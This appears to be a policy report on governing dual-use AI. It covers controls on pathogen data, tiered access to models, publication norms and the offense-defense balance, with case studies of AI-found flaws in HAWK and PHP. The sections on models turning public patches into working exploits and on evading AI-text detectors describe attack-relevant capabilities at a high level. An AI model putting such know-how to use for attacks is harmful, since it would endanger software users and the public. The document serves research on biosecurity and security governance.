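Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules stating which virus families and which kinds and amounts of data fall under each level. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying projects itself. The US funding policy of July 2026 relies more heavily on the lead scientist's own declaration.

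Bloomfield and colleagues designed the appeals process with NIH's data access committees in mind. They write that those committees can take months, that scientists have found some refusals arbitrary, and that refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. Under their system, a scientist could challenge a classification or a refused request before a neutral body. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, whose commitments under US research oversight have often been voluntary.

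Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the older US policies on dual-use research for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with objective rules, so the hardest part of the classification is still to be done.

Public support for the proposal is also less specific than it may appear. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues write that, after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, those researchers endorsed the use of data controls to prevent harmful applications of AI. Yassif, who signed the statement, describes it as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures. The signatories therefore backed the general idea a year before the five levels appeared in print.

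#### Whether sequences alone are enough

Bloomfield and colleagues themselves raise the most serious doubt about their proposal. The scale is based on the assumption that functional data are particularly important for dangerous abilities, but several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do. The authors write that they would have to revise the scale if models can learn enough from large collections of sequences.

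Evo 2 gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It was trained on DNA sequences without notes on their function, and after further training on related viruses it produced designs for small viruses that infect only bacteria. The Arc Institute reports that 16 of the 285 designs it tested worked. This is weak evidence about viruses that infect people, because the designed viruses have only 11 genes and scientists chose the goal and tested the results.

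The doubt matters because scientists have put viral sequences online for decades, and the proposal would leave them there. A rule on new data could still keep models from gaining dangerous abilities if functional data turn out to be essential, but if sequences are enough, much of the material is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to settle the question by adding and removing particular datasets and measuring how the models change, as ESM3's developers did with their filter.

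*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might do if it learned from data they can't see. Secure environments would help only if independent evaluators could use them too.

#### The outbreak objection

Scientists most need to share data about a virus when it is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal, examines how it might have affected research in 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

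As an exception, Bloomfield and colleagues would have policymakers lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. In *Science*, they suggest that expert panels could decide when to do so. The essay replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would become. A panel would have had to judge an uncertain threat quickly, and it might not yet have held its first meeting.

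The exception answers the objection once everyone recognises a pandemic, but not in its first weeks. Under the proposal's definitions, even the first genome would have counted as BDL-1, so users would have had to accept conditions before downloading it. An automatic rule might work better, such as one that suspended the restrictions as soon as a health agency reported a new virus in people and let the panel restore them later. But that would open data on a dangerous virus before anyone had weighed the risk.

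### One paper with some files held back

A digital design is harmless until someone makes it, and many laboratories buy DNA from companies that produce it to order. Many of those companies use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from several organisations, including DNA suppliers, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They found that the software missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and that updates improved detection but did not make it perfect.

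Companies that screen orders needed the details, but an attacker could have used them too. The US biosecurity board faced a similar choice over the H5N1 papers. Its plan to publish them with details removed failed partly because no agency would decide who should receive those details. For Wittmann's team, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, agreed to do this. It holds the sensitive data and software and manages access to them.

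Anyone can read the paper, which describes the general approach and main results. A researcher who wants the restricted files must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. Biosecurity experts review the request and decide whether the applicant is a legitimate researcher doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving any files. IBBIS sorts the files into tiers by hazard, so an applicant might receive some data without the most sensitive software.

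Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release files once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the cost. The company said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

The process is much like applying for human genetic data, but it is a private arrangement for one study. Its authors wanted to restrict the files, and a wealthy company could pay to store them. A university team with a similar result might have neither the money nor an organisation willing to help.

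### Access to finished models

In January 2026, NTI proposed managed access for the models themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). NTI called on developers to let only validated users work with models that add to biosecurity risks. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another essay from the University of Virginia, describes how managed access would work.

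The framework has four levels of risk. A tool that predicts which proteins bind to each other might count as very low risk and need no checks on its users. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against functional data would be at the highest level. Its users might have to document each project and have their institution oversee it. The checks also depend on the kind of access, because a developer could safely let more people use a model through an interface than download its weights.

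NTI's proposal would apply to models, and the BDL scale to data. A laboratory could follow the data rules and still publish the weights of a dangerous model. Yassif points out that a laboratory could also restrict its own model while the data remained open for anyone to train another. NTI supports controls on both models and data.

The essay's main criticism of NTI's framework is that academics have little incentive to restrict access to their models. Its author serves on committees that decide academic promotions, and says it took years to persuade such committees to value free software. Most would not give similar credit for a model behind an access system. The academic would also have to keep that system running for years, while a public release needs little upkeep once it is online. In their case studies, Carter and Butchello also found that developers had few established resources for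 assessing biosecurity risk or putting managed access into practice. In February 2026, NTI still had to define its risk tiers precisely and build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

### What journals and preprint servers can do

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop in April 2025 on how scientists should share *in silico* (purely computational) research. Feilim Mac Gabhann, who represented the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, said that 98% of published studies in computational science share their code. A journal that requires authors to share their code may be making them publish a tool that worries its editors.

 

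Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that journals usually allow exceptions for privacy and biosecurity. Editors handle biosecurity cases one at a time, often with advice from several experts, and Vinson said journals "don't really have a good general solution". Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two such cases. An editor at *Science* consulted outsiders, including federal law enforcement, about a paper on spreading genetic changes through wild populations, and limited what the paper revealed. An editor at *Nature* considered the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided not to limit it.

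Preprint servers have less time to decide. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv said the server receives about 20,000 papers a month and uses AI to flag worrying ones. Once a paper is online, people and AI systems copy it almost immediately. Removing it can also draw attention to it, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard, so leaving it up is sometimes safer. Servers therefore have to catch dangerous papers before posting them.

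Sean Ekins told the workshop that he had been unprepared when his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, wrote about the toxic molecules its program had designed. He had no training in dual-use research, had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and had no plan to reduce them. Because he owned the company, nobody oversaw his decision. Despite reviews and attempts to censor the article, it went online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People who wanted to use the technology for harm contacted him, and he refused to help. He said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

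The speakers disagreed about whether restriction works. Sigurðsson thought it was sometimes necessary but usually futile, because it delays the spread of knowledge without preventing it. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University was more hopeful that many small obstacles together might persuade someone to give up. These views are compatible if a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### Thresholds that trigger a response

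Another approach is to decide in advance which new model abilities would justify restrictions. In one example from the National Academies workshop, if a model could design a new pathogen with high fidelity, experts would have to review the work before publication. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* had recommended a similar strategy, which would also track new datasets as an early sign of what models might soon do.

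In December 2026, the US research institute RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, in which Allison Berke, Jeffrey Lee and four co-authors link particular hazardous abilities to particular policy responses. These include steps that governments can take before a model crosses a threshold. They write that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI, and that current rules can't respond to new abilities in near real time. Participants in an earlier workshop, described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, also strongly supported thresholds with predefined responses.

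Thresholds would spare most research from restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. People who disagree about future risks might also still agree on what to do if a model passed a certain test. But evaluators have to test a model before its weights are public. If they find a dangerous ability after thousands of people have downloaded the model, the planned response can protect only against later models. The BDL scale has the opposite weakness, since it would restrict some data before anyone had shown that those data make a model dangerous.

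### Current rules and proposals

Most of these ideas have no legal force:

| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virus exclusions in ESM3 and Evo 2 | Each model's original training data | In use, by the developers' choice |
| Managed access through IBBIS | Sensitive files from one study | In use, binding on those who sign the agreement |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | New pathogen data | Proposal |
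| NTI's framework | Use of biological AI models | Proposal that developers can adopt voluntarily |
| National Academies workshop | Publication of computer-based research | Discussion, with no binding rules |
| RAND's thresholds | Responses to new AI abilities | Proposal |

The US funding policy of July 2026 exempts most purely computational research, and NIH limits the sharing of generative models trained on controlled human data. Neither rule would normally stop a US researcher from publishing a model trained on the genomes of human viruses, although the same researcher cannot publish the weights of a model trained on volunteers' protected genomes.

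## Does publishing machine learning research help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing research that people could misuse can make the public more or less safe, because a paper that shows attackers how to do harm may also show defenders how to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for comparing the two effects. They apply to research results an idea from the study of war, the offense-defense balance, which describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A result is "offense-biased" if it helps attackers more than defenders. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so an offense-biased result might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

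Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, compared language models to security research when he justified publishing his team's model in full. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often hold back a flaw for only about a month, while OpenAI waited much longer. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws would apply to AI, and their framework lists what would have to be true for them to apply.

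### What helps each side

Attackers gain less from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. The same applies to defenders. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, they learn nothing new from a paper warning about it. But if a system has many hidden weaknesses, they can benefit greatly from learning about one of them.

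To use a paper, an attacker also has to find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires, such as money, equipment or practical skill. Some papers contain nearly everything an attacker needs, and others only a small part. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a description of how a detector works may show them how to avoid it.

Publication helps defenders only if somebody works on a solution, so its benefit depends partly on how many more people or organisations would start because of the paper. A solution also has to be possible. A programmer can correct a mistake in a few lines of code, but a weakness may be so basic to a system that removing it means replacing the whole system, and some attacks can overwhelm any defence.

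Finally, the solution has to reach the people at risk. A company can protect all its website's users by changing the site once. If millions of people each have to buy new hardware or change a habit, many of them won't, and a paper may harm them even though a good solution exists.

### The attackers who gain most

The attackers who gain most from a paper are skilled enough to apply its result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Experts may gain little because they could have worked out the result alone, and beginners because they can't use it.

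The range of attackers who benefit from a publication depends on the result. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers benefit from reading about it. If the release includes a tool that anyone can run, beginners benefit too. In machine learning, a new idea therefore helps experts who nearly had it themselves the most, while code is most useful to less skilled programmers and weights to people who can't afford to train the model.

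The usual compromise in machine learning is to publish the method but withhold the model's weights. This makes sense if researchers are worried about small-time fraudsters. It protects much less against a government, which can pay to train its own model and may have lacked only the method.

### Software flaws, viruses, keys and bombs

Shevlane and Dafoe used the framework to explain why other fields have such different publishing habits. The case for publishing is strongest for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch (a correction) within weeks, it usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, because that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. So security researchers can reasonably publish once the software's maker has had time to prepare.

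Knowledge about making a dangerous virus is less likely to help defenders. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and defenders could do little if someone published how to make a virus that was equally hard to vaccinate against. The argument for publishing would be stronger if doctors could develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key locks that many offices and apartment buildings use. He showed that someone with a single ordinary key could work out the master key, which opens every door. The only complete solution was to give up the convenience of master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal because people can usually fix it.

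Nuclear engineering is the extreme case of research that helps attackers more than defenders. If scientists in the 1960s had published how to enrich uranium, they would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either protect its own, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

### Why they expected AI to favour attackers more often

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with each other, which is harder to change than software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change and most people wouldn't want to lose. Warning the public that text may be fake could also lead people to distrust true reports.

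The Grover team made the common reply that AI can detect AI-generated content. But the team also found that if they threw out the articles their detector caught, it had more trouble with the rest until they trained it on many of those too. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Even a good detector may be impractical to use. To catch a cloned voice, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

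It also matters who would have made the discovery without the paper. A government running a propaganda campaign might employ researchers who could make it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, so they may need a published insight less than the attackers do.

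Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing machine learning research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They had no measurements to support this, and they expected the effect to vary within the field. The kinds of misuse have also changed since 2020. AI models now find flaws in software and cryptography, which defenders can often patch, so part of machine learning has become more like computer security.

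### A simplified model

The framework has no rule for weighing its factors against each other. This report's own simplified model reduces them to two numbers, p and f. Let p be the share of attackers who would have the knowledge without publication. Let f be the share of the harm that new defences would prevent if publication prompted people to build them. Let H be the harm if every attacker had the knowledge and nobody built new defences.

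If researchers withhold the result, only the share p of attackers can attack, so the harm is p × H. If they publish, every attacker has the knowledge, but the new defences prevent a fraction f of the harm, which leaves (1 − f) × H. Publication therefore increases the harm if p + f is less than 1.

The values below are invented to match the descriptions above, with $10 million at stake in each case.

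| Result | p | f | Harm if withheld | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.9 | $6 million | $1 million |
| Pathogen result | 0.1 | 0.1 | $1 million | $9 million |
| Voice-cloning method | 0.5 | 0.2 | $5 million | $8 million |

The voice-cloning method is the least obvious of the three cases. Publishing it helps only the half of attackers who would not otherwise have had it, but the defences are weak and prevent less harm than those attackers add.

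The model assumes that every attacker who gains access to a result can use it. For pathogens this is clearly wrong, because laboratory work takes skill. If only a fifth of the newly informed attackers could use the result, the harm after publication would fall from $9 million to about $2.5 million, which is still more than the $1 million of harm expected if the result were withheld.

It also counts all attackers equally, but a few skilled groups may do most of the damage, and they are the most likely to know the method already. If the half who could already clone voices would cause 90% of the harm, withholding the method would leave $9 million of harm, and publishing it would reduce that to $8 million. So p should be the share of the harm that attackers who already know the method would cause, which is harder to estimate than their number.

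Another assumption is that defenders do nothing unless researchers publish, but a researcher can report a flaw privately to the software's maker. If the maker then protected every user without revealing the flaw, only the 60% of attackers who already knew about it could try it, and the patch would stop 90% of the harm. The remaining harm would be $0.6 million, less than with either choice in the table. In practice, a patch often reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it.

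The model also doesn't include time. Attackers can use a paper the day it appears, while defences may take months, so f can be close to zero at first even if it ends up high. And p tends to rise as knowledge spreads and tools improve. If 85% of attackers could eventually clone voices without the paper, publishing would reduce the harm from $8.5 million to $8 million.

Finally, H is uncertain. Changing it doesn't affect which choice is better, but it does affect how much harm a mistake does. Misjudging p and f for a website's flaw may lose a company some money, while the same error about a pandemic virus could kill millions of people.

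### Coordinated disclosure of a signature scheme

Computer security researchers try to give defenders an advantage through *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Two cases from 2026 show how well this works when AI finds the flaw.

The first involved HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as an experimental system designed to resist future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack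 in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

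Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, with demonstration code. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours is not a measure of how fast experts can assess such an attack.

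In the model, f was close to 1 because withdrawing HAWK removed the danger completely. There was also almost nothing to attack, since no one relied on HAWK yet. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will find such weaknesses early. If banks and websites had already adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it one system at a time, and Anthropic's decision would have been more like Blaze's. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need a plan for attacks on cryptography in real use, and says governments, companies and academics should help write it.

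### The PHP flaws

The second case did involve software in use, the programming language PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it and the security team could not agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. Fixing it then became the team's top priority.

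Two reports on the same day suggest that p was rising quickly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Calif was auditing PHP that summer as part of an OpenAI programme, so both groups had reason to look. But the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and capable AI tools had been available for only a small part of that time.

The patch was also harder to write than the framework's usual patch. Daubois (2026) reports in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that it changed 390 files. The developers needed ten weeks from the August reports to the release, and they gave large web hosts and software distributors the fix early.

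#### How the secret got out

The developers had planned to publish on October 22. Two days earlier, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots spread after someone took it down. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a distributor, of releasing the fix early on October 21, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

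PHP's developers released the patch a day early. By then the leak had turned a routine patch into an emergency, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). As a precaution, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and some Japanese banks took their services offline.

Some attackers did not need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. How these attackers learned of the flaws matters for the model. They may have found them independently, which would mean secrecy was already failing for reasons nobody could control, or stolen the details, which would mean the developers had told too many people or the wrong ones.

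#### Whether the secrecy worked

The feared wave of break-ins did not come in the first days. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses making attempts in the first five days and found no mass exploitation. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to play down the danger. Later in October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded.

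In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) concludes that coordinated disclosure worked because the biggest hosts had the fix before most attackers knew what to look for. He also thinks the internet was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Either could explain the calm. In December the security press was still arguing about whether the response was justified or "mass hysteria", a question Irei (2026) posed in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

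Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the patch, partly because many run versions of PHP that its developers no longer support. If f were therefore about 0.5, publication would reduce harm only if more than half of the attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. That may not have been true in October, though it might have become true within months as more people searched for flaws with AI. Either way, the developers had little choice but to publish the patch, because they couldn't otherwise update millions of servers run by strangers.

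Someone disclosed a different PHP flaw without coordination two days after the October patches, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). On November 19 PHP's developers were still preparing the fix, so attackers had almost four weeks to exploit the flaw while defenders had no patch.

#### How AI changes disclosure

AI has made patches riskier to publish. Open-source developers often post a correction in their public code before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used such corrections to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Few people could once have done this quickly, but the Goldilocks zone now includes much less skilled attackers. AI also helps other attackers find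 flaws without a published clue, which raises p. Both changes leave defenders less time.

Machine learning developers can also use a form of coordinated disclosure by giving defenders access to their models first, so that they can look for flaws. Earlier in 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from the public, the PHP Foundation and a security project used it to scan PHP. The scan doesn't seem to have revealed how serious the problem was, since the team made it a priority only after the August reports. Defenders may miss some flaws even with early access.

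Warning defenders works less well for results such as a voice-cloning method. PHP has a security team that can receive a warning and write a patch, but nobody is responsible for fixing people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A researcher could warn banks and telephone companies, but they would protect only their own customers and might take years to do so.

### How much time withholding buys

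A company that withholds a model's weights delays attackers only until someone else releases a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined measure of ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

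These estimates measure general ability, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. Moonshot, for example, cut some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing its weights. The delay also depends on what the leading companies publish. If they all described their methods in full, competitors would probably catch up sooner.

Running a large open model still takes expensive equipment, which gives defenders a little more time against individual attackers. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

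AI is also getting cheaper, so attackers who cannot pay for this kind of research now may soon be able to. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of research fell at the same rate, finding an attack like the one on HAWK would cost about $7,700 after one year and about $590 after two, down from $100,000 in 2026.

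That is a rough guide, because answering a test question is much simpler than doing a week of cryptography. Estimates of how fast costs fall also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found they fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found they fall only 3.23-fold a year on a hard mathematics test. At the slowest of these rates, the attack would still cost about $31,000 after a year.

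Withholding weights probably gives defenders four months to a year. That would have been enough for PHP's developers, who needed ten weeks to write their patch, but not for the owners of old servers who may never install it. It would also be too little time to replace a widely used signature scheme or, in most cases, to develop a vaccine. A delay helps most when particular defenders know what to do and have already started; otherwise it may only postpone the same harm.

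### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to publish a result should ignore the chance that another team will soon publish it. Researchers often argue that this chance makes withholding the result pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe think it makes sense to ask whether attackers would discover the result themselves, but that instead of asking whether other scientists would publish it, researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

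Suppose five teams are close to the same voice-cloning method, and each publishes because it expects the other four to. Each paper makes little difference on its own, but together they give attackers the method. If all five teams had followed Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, attackers would have had to find the method themselves.

This choice can determine whether publishing reduces or increases harm in the simplified model. If other teams' expected papers count, p for the voice-cloning method might be 0.95, and publishing would seem to reduce the harm from $9.5 million to $8 million. If they don't count, p is 0.5 and publishing raises the harm from $5 million to $8 million.

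The rule is less convincing when other teams won't follow it. If four teams hold back and a fifth publishes a week later, the four have lost the credit and delayed publication by only a week. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 didn't hold back, and today's teams work in competing companies and countries. The rule therefore works best in a small field whose members can agree on it, as flu researchers did when they paused their H5N1 experiments. A machine learning team could at least ask its closest competitors before assuming that they will publish.

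### Marginal risk

Supporters of open models also point to knowledge and tools that are already public. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure an open model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. For example, if a fraudster can already write a convincing email without the model, the existence of such emails is not a reason to withhold it.

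Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence that the model adds to the risk. The analysis should also cover how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state any uncertainty. The researchers compared earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that most had left out part of the analysis. They concluded that, for many kinds of misuse, the research was not good enough to establish how much risk open models add.

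This is close to what the simplified model calculates. The existing risk corresponds to p, the ease of defence to f, and the marginal risk to the difference between the last two columns of the table. By that measure, publishing the voice-cloning method increases harm by $3 million, and publishing the software flaw reduces it by $5 million.

One reply is that small additions accumulate. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can carry out an attack, and each of five new models raises the share by four percentage points. Each developer can call its own addition minor, but together the five models triple the share to 30%. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the claim that a paper "only makes an incremental contribution" for the same reason they reject the claim that someone else will publish.

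Another reply is that a test of today's model may miss what people will build from it. Some critics of OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because nobody could control what it wrote about. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe were writing, other researchers had begun to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole line of research that a paper belongs to. That makes it harder to provide the evidence Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask for, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It also leaves more room for speculation, which their list was meant to limit.

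Another question is who must provide the evidence. A developer who delays releasing weights can still release them later, but can't take them back once they are out. This favours waiting when the possible harm is very large and a test could settle the matter within weeks. It is a poor reason to wait indefinitely, because critics can always imagine a harm that nobody has tested for.

Moonshot seems to have applied a marginal-risk standard when it judged Kimi K3.1 Pro against models that people could already download. But if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Marginal risk is a sound test for abilities that open models already have, because withholding another model with the same abilities protects almost nobody. When no open model has an ability yet, it is better to ask Shevlane and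 Dafoe's question about the whole field, because the first release can't be undone and every later developer will cite it to justify their own.

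## Could biology's review rules be applied to machine learning research?

Machine learning has no standard procedure for handling a result that a researcher suspects would help attackers more than defenders. Since 2019, several scholars have proposed one. Some borrow directly from biology's rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC), while others mainly want researchers to think about harm before they publish.

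### Four proposals

Hagendorff calls a result "forbidden knowledge" if it is too sensitive or dangerous to share freely. He proposes that researchers consider how much harm the result could do, how soon, how easily others could get it, how much skill they would need to misuse it, and whether anyone would notice. Researchers would then decide how much to release, from a bare idea to a finished product. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, made this kind of choice when they published an outline of the program but withheld the working code to avoid harming online poker.

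Hagendorff suggests sharing more sensitive results only with trusted partner organisations, only within the researchers' own organisation, or only in person. He would not restrict foundational research, because it has too many uses. He thinks a state AI agency could eventually manage the process.

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, offers a longer list of questions. A law professor writing shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, she thought the company had mainly considered deliberate misuse and bias. Her ten questions also cover accidents, gradual damage to political and economic institutions, whether anyone could undo the harm, whether victims would learn who had caused it, and what the public would lose if the research stayed secret. Under her proposal, researchers who withheld something would still explain what their system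 could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could judge whether the reason was a pretext.

Crootof hoped to build shared norms, and she had some evidence that they could spread. Connor Leahy replicated the full GPT-2 on his own and planned to publish it, but decided not to because he wanted to help establish responsible habits. But the two Brown University students published their version, so Leahy's decision did little to limit access to the model.

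Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, follow biology most closely. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they take the seven kinds of research that the US biosecurity board singled out in 2007 and look for a counterpart to each:

| Concern in biology | Proposed counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | More effective disinformation, faked recordings or cyberattacks |
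| Weakening immunity or vaccines | Outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Resisting treatment or evading detection | Behaviour that is hard to predict or detect |
| Helping an agent spread | Disguising malicious code or intentions |
| Changing which hosts it can infect | Lowering the cost of attacks, so that more people can attempt them |
| Making a population more susceptible | Making people more dependent on AI-generated text |
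| Creating a new agent or reviving an old one | New kinds of harm |

Some of these analogies are loose. For example, a virus's host range determines who can become a victim, while its proposed counterpart concerns who can become an attacker. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also conclude that research on powerful generative models in general should count as DURC, which would give up the category's main advantage, its narrowness.

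The proposed rules would let the research continue. Developers would test each model for deliberate abuse, let independent testers look for other harms, and publish the results with the model. They would also check their training data and put hidden marks in the model's output so that people could recognise it as machine-made. A researcher with a new training method but no finished model would have little to do under these rules.

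In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) proposes that researchers assess the risk of misuse earlier, at the beginning of a project, because AI is so difficult to govern. They would use a checklist and pre-register their work, recording the plan before they start. Research ethics committees would evaluate the potential for misuse, somewhat as they review medical studies. If the register were public, pre-registration could create its own risk by showing attackers which projects to watch.

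### Three invented papers

In a DURC-style review, the reviewers ask roughly three questions. Does the research belong to a listed category? Could someone misuse the result with little or no further work? Would the harm be large? If all three answers are yes, they look for ways to reduce the risk. Suppose a committee put these questions to three papers, using Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories as its list.

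| | Cheaper training method | Voice-cloning system | Model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed category? | Yes, like almost any gain in efficiency | Yes | Yes |
| Usable with little further work? | No | Yes, with the weights | Yes, with the weights |
| Large harm? | Impossible to estimate | Many small harms | Potentially |
| Is it DURC? | No | Unclear | Yes |
| What should the team do? | Publish | Keep the weights or add safeguards | Unclear |

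The first paper describes a way to train any language model for half the usual cost. The committee would clear it, because a reader would still have to collect data, train a model and find a harmful use for it, which is far more than a minor modification.

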